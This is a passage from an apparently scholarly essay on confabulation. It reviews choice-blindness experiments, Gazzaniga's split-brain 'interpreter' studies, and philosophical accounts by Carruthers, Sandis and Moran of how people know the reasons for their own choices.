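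These results could mean that distrust makes people look more carefully, or that it makes them more willing to report a suspicion. In the second and third experiments, people who expected incompetence also reported slightly more swaps that had not happened, which suggests they needed less evidence before pressing the button. But politeness is unlikely to explain most of the unreported swaps, because the button made reporting easy and students in the first experiment still reported only about one in five.

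Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap produces a noisy error signal, which a person reports only if it passes a threshold. Vogel, Johansson and colleagues (2022), in *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*, sketch a similar account based on Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. On their account, people miss swaps when their trust in what they are shown overrides the cues that something is wrong. We can write this as

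odds of a swap after seeing the face = odds beforehand × strength of the evidence,

where the strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the person would be to feel that the face is wrong if there had been a swap than if there had not.

Suppose the feeling that something is off is 20 times more likely after a swap than without one. A participant who expects only one face in 1,000 to be wrong starts with odds of 1:999 that this one is. The feeling raises the odds to 20:999, a probability of about 2%, so she concludes that she misremembered. If she instead expects one face in four to be wrong, the same feeling raises the odds from 1:3 to 20:3, a probability of about 87%. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people with equally good memories could reach opposite conclusions. The line between noticing and not noticing is also not always clear, since a participant may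 register that something is off and then sincerely dismiss it.

### Telling people to look for swaps

If people stay silent because they think the swaps are part of the task, or because complaining seems rude, telling them to report swaps should remove that reason. Vogel and colleagues report that some people still accept faces they didn't choose when told to look for false feedback. Vogel gives figures for an online experiment of this design, in which 200 people each faced eight swaps and could press a button to say they actually preferred the other face. The half who received no warning missed 58% of the swaps. The other half, who were told that there would be manipulations and that they should try to detect them, still missed 24%.

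Participants who noticed a swap but kept quiet probably don't explain the 24%, because they had good reason to speak up. Some participants may have been careless, and others may have forgotten which of two similar strangers they had picked, but few are likely to have kept quiet out of politeness. Still, people who had been told to look for swaps spotted them most of the time, as Johansson and colleagues had expected.

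The fall from 58% to 24% is harder to interpret. Some people in the group without a warning may have noticed swaps and said nothing, while others may have missed swaps that they would have caught if they had been checking each face against their memory. A warning would increase reports of swaps in both cases. People who received no warning were also less likely to catch their first swap the later it came. Vogel suggests that they may have come to trust the feedback after a run of accurate trials, as we would expect from the Bayesian account.

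People may also speak up more when they care about the choice. Grassi and colleagues suggest that people complain when having the wrong item bothers them more than showing distrust would. They cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of the swaps, and another in which people noticed nearly all the changes to their answers about their own rule-breaking. But in Tübingen, participants who believed that correct choices would improve their chances in a prize draw reported no more swaps than the others.

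### Whether people forget what they chose

Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, tested whether false feedback damages people's memory of their original answer. They asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic 20 women's faces looked, on a scale from 1 to 10. Two seconds after each rating, the face appeared again with the rating beside it, and for half the faces participants typed their reasons. On three of these trials, the computer showed a rating three points away from the one the participant had given.

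Participants objected to 107 of the 264 altered ratings, or nearly 41%. The article's abstract gives this as the percentage they missed, but the detailed results show that they missed about 59%. After filling in some questionnaires, participants learned that some of their ratings had been changed and tried to recall the originals.

Participants recalled 46% of their ratings exactly, whether or not the computer had altered them. They gave the altered rating as their own in only about 3% of cases. When Sagana and colleagues accepted any answer within one point of the original rating, participants recalled about 85% of the ratings that had been altered. People who had missed a change recalled their original rating less often (43%) than people who had caught it (52%), but the difference was not statistically reliable.

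Forgetting therefore can't explain most of the silence in this experiment, unless participants were rating the faces again from scratch and reaching similar answers. But the results fit two other explanations equally well. Participants may have noticed the altered ratings and kept quiet, or they may have remembered their own ratings but not compared them with the ones on the screen until someone told them about the changes. The memory test in Tübingen is ambiguous in the same way, because people who missed a swap can still identify it later if they remember accurately.

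An interview can also help people draw on what they remember. Marchant and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which Claire Petitmengin and colleagues used an elicitation interview, a technique for helping people recall and describe how they did something. The detection rate was 33% without the interview and 80% with it. The interview may have fixed the choice more firmly in memory, or made participants readier to trust their memory over what the experimenter showed them. Either way, many people who would ordinarily have let the swap pass could keep track of what they had chosen.

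### When preferences follow the swap

The best reply from defenders of choice blindness is based on people's later choices. A participant who secretly knows that she chose the other face should go back to it when she next has the chance. Yet Vogel cites many studies, covering faces, gambles, investments and political attitudes, in which people who didn't report a swap later moved towards the option they had originally rejected. In a brain-scanning study of 57 people, Vogel found that participants repeated their original choice less consistently after an unreported swap than after an ordinary trial, a difference of 25%.

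Memories can shift in the same way. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers secretly altered people's answers about an event they had witnessed. Most of those who missed the alterations later gave answers that were much less consistent with their original ones on the altered questions than on the unaltered ones.

The shift in preferences may partly reflect which swaps people fail to report. In Tübingen, participants reported fewer swaps when they had been less confident in their choice. Unreported swaps therefore include many close calls, which people often reverse when they choose again, even without a swap. Comparing unreported swaps with all ordinary trials thus overstates the swap's effect. The evidence for a shift is also disputed, since Vogel cites the Singapore experiment as showing a change in preferences, while Grassi and colleagues cite it as evidence against one.

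A real shift would not prove that people missed the swap either. People who notice that the picture is wrong but argue for it anyway may persuade themselves, and those who accept it because it seems just as good have already changed their minds, so we should expect them to choose it again. The results on memory support this objection. In the experiment by Sagana and colleagues, people's recalled ratings drifted towards the altered ones by about the same amount whether or not they had noticed the change.

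People can also go along with a swap without adopting the preference. Vogel describes a study in which pairs of people chose a flatmate together from photographs. When a pair accepted a swapped choice, they were more likely to choose the person they had accepted when they later decided together. But when they chose separately, their preferences had not changed. They may have been keeping to what they thought they had agreed.

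In Vogel's online experiment, people who had been told to look for swaps and report them also became more likely to choose a face after failing to report that it was the wrong one. Silent noticing is a harder way to explain the shift in this group, because they had little reason to hide what they noticed. Close calls may still account for some of it.

Defenders also point out that people who score high on measures of social desirability or compliance are no more likely to let a swap pass. Vogel lists several studies that found this, and *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found no support for the idea that people are responding to social demands. Grassi and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. The silent participants in Tübingen most often said they had assumed the swap was deliberate. These questionnaires would miss that reason, because people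 can make that assumption without an unusual desire for approval.

The brain scans can also be interpreted in more than one way. Vogel found increased activity in areas linked to monitoring rewards and errors when people reported a swap, but no area that became more active when they did not report one. This counts against the idea that people notice swaps and keep quiet. However, people explaining a swapped choice showed more activity in areas associated with checking memories and effortful control than people explaining a real one. Vogel suggests that they were struggling to reconcile a true memory with a false belief about their choice. But someone who knew the face was wrong and was trying to think of something nice to say about it might show the same pattern.

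### Cooperating or confabulating

Whether a participant is confabulating depends on what she believes when she answers. If she briefly suspected an error but then decided to trust the experimenter, she now believes that she chose this face, so she is confabulating just as much as someone who missed the swap.

Grassi and colleagues write that eight of the ten silent participants in Tübingen "confabulated reasons" for the picture on the screen. But if these people knew they had chosen the other picture, they were not sincerely reporting what had caused their choice. The experimenter had asked them to explain their choice of this image, and they did their best with a request that seemed to be part of the task. They resemble Swati, the imaginary shopper who hears "why did you choose this pair?" as an invitation to defend it. If a participant had instead changed her mind, her reasons may accurately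 explain why she likes the picture now, even though they do not explain her original choice.

We therefore can't treat every unreported swap as confabulation. The man who said he preferred blondes, after choosing a dark-haired woman, was confabulating only if he believed he had chosen the blonde. A researcher could find out by asking him, right after his explanation and before revealing anything, whether this was the face he had picked. The question would make him watch for further swaps, so it would have to come after the last one.

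## The split-brain interpreter

In most choice-blindness experiments, participants who miss the swap could have caught it by checking the picture against their memory. Split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of their brains, had no such check. A researcher could show a picture to the half that does not speak, watch the patient act on it, and ask why. The half that answered had not seen the picture, yet patients often gave a sensible reason.

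Michael Gazzaniga, who began testing split-brain patients in 1961, concluded that a process in the left hemisphere of the brain produces explanations for a person's behaviour, whatever caused it. He calls this process the interpreter. His conclusion combines three claims: that split-brain patients invent explanations, that a left-hemisphere process produces them, and that the same process is at work when people with intact brains explain themselves. The evidence for each claim is different, and it is weakest for the third.

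### Cutting the corpus callosum

The corpus callosum is a thick band of nerve fibres joining the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons cut it as a last resort in severe epilepsy, to stop seizures from spreading. They usually leave several smaller connections intact, but in some patients they cut those too. After recovering, patients walk, talk and behave so normally that researchers in the 1940s thought the operation had no effect on thinking.

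Tests that reveal an effect depend on how the brain is wired. When someone looks straight ahead, her left hemisphere receives what is to the right of that point, and her right hemisphere receives what is to the left. Each eye sends information to both hemispheres, so researchers can't isolate one by covering an eye. Instead, they flash a picture to one side for about a quarter of a second, before the patient can move her eyes towards it. Each hemisphere also controls the fingers of the opposite hand, although both can move either upper arm. In most people, only the left hemisphere can produce speech.

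In *Interview with Michael Gazzaniga* (2011), Gazzaniga describes testing his first patient, W.J., before and after surgery. Beforehand, W.J. could name pictures on either side and objects in either hand. A month after the operation, he could describe pictures on the right but not on the left. When Gazzaniga asked him to point instead of speak, he also responded correctly to the pictures on the left.

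Researchers often write that a hemisphere saw, chose or said something. Marinsek and Gazzaniga (2016) explain in *A Split-Brain Perspective on Illusionism* that this is shorthand, and that "the left hemisphere" strictly means the whole patient minus the disconnected right hemisphere.

### The claw and the snow scene

For many years, researchers asked split-brain patients what they had seen. Gazzaniga and his student Joseph LeDoux then began asking patients why they had done something. Their best-known example, published in 1978, involved a patient called P.S. They showed one picture to each of his hemispheres and asked him to point, with each hand, to a related picture among several in front of him. Gazzaniga retells the example in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998).

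| | Left hemisphere | Right hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| Picture shown | Chicken claw | Snow scene |
| Hand used | Right | Left |
| Picture chosen | Chicken | Shovel |
| Information available when the question came | The claw, and where both hands were pointing | The snow scene, and where both hands were pointing |
| Able to answer aloud | Yes | No |

Both choices were sensible, since a chicken has claws and a shovel is useful in snow. According to *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, when the experimenter asked P.S. to explain them, he began, "Oh, that's simple". He said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

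P.S.'s explanation of the shovel left out the snow scene, which was almost certainly why his left hand had pointed to the shovel. But it was a reasonable guess given the information available to his left hemisphere. He had seen a claw, he could see himself pointing to a chicken and a shovel, and he knew he was supposed to choose related pictures. An onlooker who had missed the snow scene might have suggested a chicken shed too. If he was confabulating, it was because he sincerely gave this guess as his reason when he could have said he didn't know.

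The question may have encouraged P.S. to give a reason. In MPR News' *The roots of consciousness*, Gazzaniga recalls asking it "sort of confrontationally". P.S. may also have thought he was being asked how the shovel related to the other pictures, in which case his answer was a good one. We can't tell from a single exchange which question he thought he was answering.

### Actions that patients explained afterwards

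This ambiguity matters less when a patient obeys a command, because he is not being asked to match anything. P.S. could read with both hemispheres but speak only with the left. *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes a test in which the command "stand up" was flashed to his right hemisphere. When the experimenter asked why he had stood, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch." The paper calls this pure confabulation, since his left hemisphere had not received the command.

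Marinsek and Gazzaniga describe a patient who stood up after the same command but said he was thirsty and wanted a drink. They don't name him, so this may be a different occasion or another version of the same story. In another test, a patient saw "smile" with the right hemisphere and "face" with the left, and drew a smiling face. When the experimenter asked why, he replied, "What do you want, a sad face? Who wants a sad face around?" His answer sounds more like a defence of the drawing than a claim about what caused it.

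A patient, L.B., gave three pictures in a row a thumbs-down with his left hand after seeing them with his right hemisphere. When the experimenter asked about the third, he said, "Guess I'm antisocial." He treated the gesture as evidence about his character, but he may have been joking, and the word "guess" suggests he was not very sure.

In a more recent case, reported by Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, a patient called T.J. tried to copy patterns with coloured cubes. With her right hand, she couldn't even arrange four cubes in a square, and she eventually said that something was wrong with her vision. With her left hand, she then quickly completed five of six patterns, so poor eyesight was not the problem. Bekir and colleagues acknowledge that the observation is anecdotal. T.J. was also explaining a failure rather than a choice,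 and blurred vision is a natural thing to suspect when a simple puzzle goes wrong.

Together, these episodes are good evidence that split-brain patients sometimes explain an action without access to its cause. They don't show how common this is, because researchers have mostly described striking answers without counting how often patients gave a mistaken reason, a correct one or none. The command cases also depend on unusual patients. Gazzaniga writes in Scientific American that most people's right hemispheres can't handle even rudimentary language, so most patients could not have read the commands.

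Patients don't always claim the left hand's actions as their own. One early patient complained of opening a door with her right hand while trying to push it shut with her left. She explained this by blaming the muscles on her left side, not by saying that she had wanted the door closed. Another patient drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after researchers flashed the word "Texas" to his right hemisphere. de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, say that his comments showed no insight into why he had drawn it. Patients readily say that they saw nothing when a picture appears on the left. They seem more willing to admit ignorance of what they saw than of why they acted, perhaps because seeing nothing is a normal experience and acting for no reason is not.

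### What the interpreter is supposed to do

Marinsek and Gazzaniga define the interpreter as a cognitive module, based in the left hemisphere, that creates causal explanations. Gazzaniga adds that it does so regardless of circumstances. On this hypothesis, the interpreter can explain actions it did not cause by using whatever information is available about a person's behaviour and surroundings, and its explanations also help the person feel like a single agent. *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* links the interpreter to left-hemisphere regions that include parts of the prefrontal cortex, and treats it as dependent on inference as well as language.

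LeDoux and his co-authors use Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance to suggest a possible motive for these explanations. Festinger held that people feel uncomfortable when events conflict with their expectations. A patient who stands up without having decided to could relieve this discomfort by finding a reason. Nisbett and Wilson's account of how healthy people explain themselves doesn't require such a motive.

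The spoken explanations do not by themselves show that the left hemisphere has a special process. If only the left hemisphere can speak, every spoken explanation will come from it, even if both hemispheres are equally good at working out causes. To show that the left hemisphere is special, researchers need tests that both hemispheres can take without speaking.

George Wolford, Michael Miller and Gazzaniga published one such test in 2000. A light appeared at either the top or the bottom of a screen, and participants had to guess where it would appear next. It appeared at the top 80% of the time, in random order. Healthy people soon notice that the top is more common, but they still try to work out the sequence, and they are right only about 68% of the time. This is the score we would expect if they guess "top" on 80% of trials without being able to predict the order:

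0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Someone who always guessed "top" would be right 80% of the time. Rats tend to settle on this strategy, and so do split-brain patients using the right hemisphere, according to Gazzaniga's account in Scientific American. When the patients use the left hemisphere, they look for a pattern, and they always have a theory about it when asked.

Memory tests also support this account. When split-brain patients were tested on material they had seen earlier, the left hemisphere falsely recognised many new items, while the right hemisphere was more accurate. Gazzaniga infers that the left hemisphere fits memories into a general account of what happened and adds details that suit it. Miller also found activity in left prefrontal regions when healthy people recalled something false.

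These results support the idea that the left hemisphere is quicker to look for patterns and fill gaps. But looking for a pattern in flashing lights is a different task from explaining why one stood up, and participants can score 68% without giving a reason for anything. The right hemisphere can also interpret events in some ways. Marinsek and Gazzaniga cite an experiment in which it judged whether one moving shape had caused another to move, and Paul Corballis used the phrase "right-hemisphere interpreter" in the title of a 2003 article on visual and spatial processing. So there is better evidence for a left-hemisphere specialisation than for the claim that it produces people's explanations of their own behaviour.

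### What the silent hemisphere can report

P.S.'s right hemisphere could not speak, but it could report some of what he felt and wanted. Marinsek and Gazzaniga review experiments from 1977 in which LeDoux, Donald Wilson and Gazzaniga showed words to one hemisphere at a time and asked P.S. to rate them by pointing. On a scale from 1 (good) to 7 (bad), the two hemispheres' ratings differed by at least four points for six of the twelve words. P.S. rated "mother" and his own name, Paul, as good with his left hemisphere and bad with his right.

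In a second experiment, P.S. rated how much he liked each of 16 words. The hemispheres gave the same answer for 12 of them, and both disliked "Nixon". Changing the question from how good a word was to how much he liked it apparently removed most of the disagreement, so the first experiment may not show settled differences of opinion.

Researchers also put questions to P.S.'s right hemisphere and had him spell the answers in Scrabble tiles with his left hand. He spelled his name and his girlfriend's name, and described his mood as "good". When they asked what job he wanted, he spelled "automobile race", although he routinely said aloud that he wanted to be a draftsman.

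Marinsek and Gazzaniga conclude that both hemispheres can introspect. They consider whether the right hemisphere was only producing learned associations, as when L.B. gave Hitler a thumbs-down, but think the Scrabble answers make this less likely because the tiles allow so many possible replies.

If they are right, P.S.'s mistaken explanations don't show that he had no access to his reasons. His right hemisphere might have been able to report the snow scene if someone had asked it. A researcher could test this by asking a similar patient to spell out, with the left hand, why that hand had pointed to the shovel. The 1977 answers are weaker evidence about reasons, because they concern what P.S. liked and wanted, not what produced those feelings.

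### How divided the patients are

The usual interpretation of the claw test assumes that information about the snow scene stayed in the right hemisphere. De Haan and colleagues describe several findings that complicate this assumption. Wherever something appears in their field of view, patients can accurately report its presence and location, either aloud or with either hand. When earlier patients said they saw nothing on the left, they may have meant that they saw something they couldn't identify or name.

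Yair Pinto and colleagues reported in 2017 that a split-brain patient's performance depended heavily on which side a picture appeared, but not on how he responded. For instance, he was better at matching pictures on the left, even when he answered aloud or with his right hand. On the classic account, he should have struggled to respond in either way to those pictures, because only his right hemisphere received them. Pinto and colleagues concluded that perception was split but control over responses was still unified.

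*Split-Brain* sets out three possible explanations, which could all be partly true. Information may pass through deeper brain connections that surgeons leave intact. Each hemisphere may have some control over the hand on its own side. Or the hemispheres may exchange cues through the body. Lukas Volz and Gazzaniga favour the last, noting that patients have had years to learn such cues.

Gazzaniga had noticed this kind of cueing early on. In the 2011 interview, he describes flashing a green light to the right hemisphere of a patient called N.G., who would guess aloud that it was red. Her right hemisphere could hear the wrong answer, and after a slight twitch she would try another colour. Cueing can also make separate actions look coordinated. In Scientific American, Gazzaniga describes a patient who saw "bow" with one hemisphere and "arrow" with the other, then drew a bow and arrow. The researchers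 first thought his brain had combined the words. But when they showed him "sky" and "scraper", he drew a sky above a scraper instead of a tall building. The hemispheres had taken turns with the pencil, each drawing the word it had seen.

Bekir and colleagues, including Gazzaniga and Volz, took up the dispute by testing new patients. They touched a blindfolded patient's finger and asked the patient to indicate the matching spot on either the same hand or the other one. T.J., whose corpus callosum had been completely cut, got 26 of 26 trials right within the same hand but only 4 of 30 across hands, fewer than the seven or eight expected from guessing. Two other patients with complete cuts also did well within a hand and poorly across hands. Bekir and colleagues found no sign of unified control over responses and suggest that cueing may explain Pinto's results.

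A fourth patient, B.T., still had about a centimetre of the splenium, the rear end of the corpus callosum. Researchers expected him to combine visual information across the hemispheres but not touch. He got all ten touch trials right both within and across hands, and showed no signs of disconnection on any other test. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, 2025) reports brain scans showing widespread coordination between the hemispheres in patients with some of these rear fibres intact, and severely disrupted coordination in patients with complete cuts.

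These findings strengthen Gazzaniga's case that a complete cut isolates information, but they come from few patients and, in the behavioural tests, few trials. B.T. also had about six years to adapt before the tests, while the others took them between six months and three years after surgery. The University of California, Santa Barbara announced the work in Fernandez (2025), *New findings in split-brain science*, and claimed in a heading that minimal connections can "unify consciousness". Bekir and colleagues measured whether a patient could use information from one hemisphere to respond with the other, which is more modest than showing that consciousness is unified.

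De Haan and colleagues, who include both Pinto and Volz, conclude that there is not enough evidence to say whether a split-brain patient has one conscious mind or two. The answer affects what kind of mistake P.S. made. If he had two minds, the one that spoke was explaining the other's choice, much as an observer explains a stranger's behaviour. If he had one mind whose parts could no longer share information properly, he was mistaken about his own choice, which is closer to what supposedly happens in healthy people.

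### From split brains to intact ones

Gazzaniga recalls P.S.'s chicken-shed answer in the MPR News interview and says that "we do that all day long", turning our impulses, emotions and behaviour into a story that fits. Marinsek and Gazzaniga write more cautiously that the interpreter is easier to see in split-brain patients but probably also contributes to everyone's sense of unity and control.

The operation cut P.S. off from the information he needed to explain his choice. Before his surgery, W.J. could name pictures on both sides, so he could presumably have easily linked a shovel to a snow scene. B.T. could share information between his hemispheres with only a centimetre of callosum left. People with an intact callosum should therefore rarely face P.S.'s problem, so we can learn little from his answer about how often they explain themselves wrongly.

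Healthy people who misreport their reasons also seem to lack different information than split-brain patients do. *Reason and less* discusses people who choose the more attractive of two equally qualified candidates and then cite qualifications, and it warns that the differences between this and split-brain confabulation may be greater than the similarities. The interviewer has seen both faces and could describe them, but she doesn't know that attractiveness influenced her. The speaking half of P.S.'s brain, however, had never received the snow scene. Different processes may therefore produce the false explanations in the two cases.

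Gazzaniga can reply that surgery only exposes a division that exists in every brain. In his view, the brain consists of many specialised systems, most of which work outside awareness, so the systems that produce speech must always explain behaviour from incomplete information. An experiment with Gail Risse, described in his memoir, *Michael S. Gazzaniga*, offers some support. Patients felt an object with their left hand while an anaesthetic had put their left hemisphere to sleep. After that hemisphere woke up, they said they had no idea what they had held, but seconds later they pointed to the matching object with their left hand. They had information that they could use but not put into words. However, they admitted their ignorance instead of inventing an answer, and their speaking hemisphere had been asleep when they felt the object.

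Gazzaniga can also point to people who have had neither surgery nor an anaesthetic. Healthy people look for patterns in the guessing test, as patients do with the left hemisphere. He also argues that people readily invent explanations for bodily arousal, such as a racing heart, when they don't know its cause. The participants who overlooked the dummy pill in Nisbett and Schachter's shock experiment are a similar case.

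This reply makes the hypothesis more plausible, but it means that the evidence must come mostly from experiments on healthy people rather than from split-brain patients. Those experiments suggest that people often explain themselves by inference. They were not designed to show that the inference takes place in a left-hemisphere module, or that the same process produced P.S.'s answer.

Even if everyone has an interpreter, it need not usually be wrong. It can construct correct explanations when it has good information, so the hypothesis is compatible with the accurate reports that Morris and colleagues found. P.S. explained two choices in the same answer. He was almost certainly wrong about why he had pointed to the shovel, but he was probably right that he had pointed to the chicken because of the claw.

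## Causes of a choice and reasons for it

P.S. gave a sensible reason for choosing the shovel, since people do use shovels to clean out chicken sheds, even if that reason did not cause his choice. People can be wrong about what caused a choice and still know what they wanted, or what they think justifies it. Most experiments on confabulation test only whether people know the causes of their choices. Philosophers disagree about how much the results cast doubt on other kinds of self-knowledge.

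### Reading one's own mind

In *The Opacity of Mind*, Carruthers (2011) argues that we work out our own thoughts with the same mental faculty we use to work out other people's. This faculty, which he calls mindreading, interprets words, behaviour and circumstances. When we apply it to ourselves, we have extra evidence, such as the sentences and images that run through our heads, but we still have to interpret it. His theory contradicts the traditional philosophical view that each of us knows our own thoughts in a way that nobody else can.

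Carruthers makes some exceptions. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Opacity of Mind*, he accepts that people know what they are seeing, hearing and picturing without interpretation, and also know feelings such as a current wish for something. His claim covers judgements, decisions, beliefs and intentions. He summarises the case in an essay, *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011), and his argument from confabulation runs roughly like this:

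1. People sincerely credit themselves with thoughts that they almost certainly never had.
2. They do this with ordinary, recent thoughts that they should have been attending to.
3. They make these mistakes when the evidence would also mislead them about someone else.
4. A faculty that interprets oneself and other people in the same way would produce this pattern.
5. Nobody has explained the pattern as well by supposing that people also have direct access to their thoughts.
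6. So people probably know their own thoughts only by interpretation.

This goes further than Nisbett and Wilson, who accepted that people know what they are thinking and doubted only that they know how they came to think it.

Carruthers's main example comes from research on cognitive dissonance. In a typical experiment, students who oppose a rise in tuition fees write an essay in favour of one. Some believe they had little choice, while others sign a statement that they agreed freely. Both groups argue equally well, but only those who think they chose freely report less opposition afterwards. But if these students first answer a question about how important the issue is, they call it unimportant and then report as much opposition as before.

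Carruthers infers that these students had not changed their minds before they answered. They felt bad about what they had done, gave the answer that made them feel better, and then believed what they had said. If they had known they still opposed the rise, they would have known they were lying, which should have made them feel worse.

In a comment on the essay, the philosopher Dominic Murphy suggests that the students did change their minds, though for a bad reason. If so, they reported their new opinion correctly and just didn't know what had produced it. Carruthers replies that nobody has described how a question could make someone replace one belief with another. But people do sometimes form an opinion while answering a question, and whichever question came first might have prompted the change. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people don't know why they hold an opinion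 than that they don't know which opinion they hold.

### Whether some errors show one method

The main objection to Carruthers is that mistakes in some cases do not show that people use the same method in all of them. Another commentator, Georges Rey, compares confabulation to an experiment in which people fail to notice a black heart in a rapidly displayed pack of cards. Nobody concludes from this that their eyes don't work. Rey suggests that the mind labels its own states, much as a computer marks files as documents or photographs. People could usually read these labels but might ignore them when distracted or when they wanted to think well of themselves.

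Carruthers replies that this account is compatible with the evidence but doesn't predict it. If people have two ways of knowing their thoughts, we need to know in advance when they use each one. Otherwise, a defender of the account can blame any mistake on inattention. His own theory predicts that people will be wrong about themselves whenever the available cues would mislead them about somebody else.

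Rey also asks how interpretation could work for a man lying awake in bed with an ache in his leg, an advertising jingle in his head, images of Paris and a memory of a trivial encounter with a neighbour. The man has no behaviour to interpret, yet he is confident that he is looking forward to Paris and resents the neighbour. Carruthers points out that we can hear hope or doubt in a friend's voice on the telephone without seeing her. He thinks we understand our inner speech in the same way, with help from images and feelings. But someone might picture Paris while planning a trip or while remembering one, and Carruthers does not explain in detail how people can tell so quickly which they are doing.

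*Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* distinguishes between the claim that people know themselves less reliably than they suppose and the claim that they know themselves by the same method they use to know others. Carruthers leaves open whether people judge their own attitudes more accurately than other people's. He can therefore accept Morris and colleagues' finding that people described their choices of homes and films better than observers who had seen every choice. His explanation would be that the participants also had their own inner speech and mental images to interpret. Researchers could test this by asking participants to think aloud and giving observers the recordings. If the observers then did as well as the participants, that would support Carruthers. If they still did worse, he would have to attribute the difference to images, feelings or other evidence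 missing from the recordings.

### What the question "why?" asks for

Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, argues that psychologists have often misunderstood people's answers. He distinguishes the consideration on which someone acts from whatever explains why that consideration appealed to them. In his example, Professor Moody gives an essay a low mark because he finds its reference to the singer Julio Iglesias pedestrian, though in another mood he might have found it imaginative. His mood explains the mark, but Sandis thinks it would be a mistake to call the mood Moody's "real reason", since Moody never considered it when deciding what mark to give.

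Part of the ambiguity is in the word "reason". Mad cow disease may be the reason for a cow's death, but it is not the cow's reason for dying. Similarly, the position of a pair of stockings might be the reason a shopper chose them without being *her* reason for choosing them. If she is asked why she chose them and takes this as a request for her reason, she can answer correctly without mentioning position.

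Other people may take the question as a request for a justification, as Swati did in Bortolotti's example. A justification need not include any claim about the past, but someone who names the consideration she acted on is making such a claim and can be wrong about it. Either kind of answer can leave out a cause of the choice without being a failed attempt to name one.

The studies by Morris and colleagues offer some of the best support for Sandis's view. Participants knew fairly well how much a home's size or kitchen had mattered to them, and these were considerations they could act on. The results also show that considerations and causes are not entirely separate. If someone really chose homes for their size, changing the sizes should change her choices, so researchers can check whether size was her reason.

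Sandis uses a similar test, asking whether people would have made the same choice whatever they believed about the product. In one of his examples, from Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957), housewives spent a few weeks trying identical detergent from three differently coloured boxes. They complained that the detergent from the yellow box was too strong and that the one from the blue box left clothes looking dirty, but they praised the third. If Packard's account is accurate, the boxes probably affected the women's verdict by changing what they believed about the detergents, so they may have been right about why they preferred one of them even though their beliefs about the detergents were false.

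#### Stockings

The stockings fit this pattern if lying on the right made a pair look sheerer and the shopper chose it for that reason, just as Sylvia chose hers because she thought it was the brightest. Nobody recorded what shoppers thought of each pair before they chose, so the stocking study doesn't confirm that position works by changing people's beliefs about the goods, though Sandis says the evidence does confirm this. If a shopper decided that her pair was sheerer only when the interviewer asked for a reason, she gave a false account of what she had acted on.

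Nearly all the shoppers also denied that position could have affected their choice. Sandis asks exactly what question they were answering. A shopper might have meant only that she did not count position in a pair's favour. But whether position had an effect is most naturally a question about causes, and as a group the shoppers answered it wrongly.

#### The swapped face

A participant who praises the smile in a swapped photograph may be explaining why she now likes that picture. The philosophy blog Imperfect Cognitions (2015) suggests that people asked why they prefer something may instead give their reasons for liking it, especially if the preference is slight or the question unexpected. Someone torn between strawberry tart and cheesecake, for example, could sincerely praise either.

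This doesn't excuse the participant who chose a brunette and then cited his preference for blondes, because he made a false claim about the past. Sandis accepts that people who defend a swapped choice are confabulating, but suggests that they may do so because they had no reason for choosing. That may be true of some, but others may have had a good reason for their original choice and given a different one for the picture in their hand.

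#### The shovel

Sandis's distinction could be used to defend P.S.'s remark about the chicken shed, but not his explanation for obeying the command to stand up. "I needed to stretch" is a claim about what he had felt a moment earlier, and it was probably false. The evidence gives us reason to doubt both that he felt a need to stretch and that this made him stand up.

Sandis warns against drawing conclusions about everyday action from experiments on split-brain patients, because he thinks people do not act for reasons in those experiments. His warning is relevant to how often healthy people make similar mistakes, but it does not make P.S.'s answer any more accurate.

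#### Reasons that do no work

Sandis also sees confabulation in a study by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose participants read about an adult brother and sister who have sex once. The siblings use two forms of contraception, enjoy the experience and feel closer afterwards. Most participants said this was wrong. Some worried about a baby or psychological harm, although the story was designed to rule out both. Participants gave up one reason after another but rarely changed their minds, so their judgement evidently didn't depend on those reasons. Haidt thinks disgust produced it. Bortolotti notes that some people may think incest breaks a moral rule whatever its consequences, and they might reasonably have no further reason to give.

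### Deciding what one thinks

A person asked whether she believes it will rain will probably look at the sky instead of examining her mind. Richard Moran builds on this observation in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). Strijbos and de Bruin explain in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping* (2015) that, for Moran, a person normally answers a question about her beliefs by considering what is true. By deciding whether it will rain, she also settles what she believes. Other people defer to her about her beliefs because she is responsible for them (in Moran's words, "it is his business what he thinks about something"), and not necessarily because she is the best observer of them.

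Carruthers accepts part of this view, agreeing that people answer questions about their beliefs by consulting what they know about the world. He conceded this when the philosopher Jordi Fernandez objected that he knew, without interpreting any behaviour, that he believed there were no clowns on Jupiter. But Carruthers thinks people learn what they believe only by interpreting their answer afterwards. Moran thinks that answering also commits the speaker to a view, and that observers cannot make this commitment for her, however well they interpret her.

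A shopper who says "I prefer this pair for its knit" may be deciding what to value in stockings. If so, she can speak with authority about her preference from then on. But her decision can't make the knit the cause of a choice she has already made.

A sincere commitment may also fail to govern what someone does. Strijbos and de Bruin imagine a parent who repeatedly concludes that time with the children matters more than promotion, but keeps working late. Eventually, the parent's spouse stops listening. Strijbos and de Bruin draw on the philosopher Victoria McGeer to argue that people earn authority by living up to what they say about themselves. Good arguments may not be enough for this, and people may also need to change a routine or ask friends for help. Moran thinks people who use such techniques are treating their own minds from the outside, but Strijbos and de Bruin think using them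 can be a way of taking responsibility.

They apply this idea to a shopper who wrongly says that she chose a pair for its knit, but afterwards always buys that knit and recommends it to friends. They suggest that her later behavior makes her stated preference true, and that she has authority over it from then on. They accept that she was still wrong about what caused the original choice. Her later purchases show only that she cares about knit now.

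### Commitments based on false feedback

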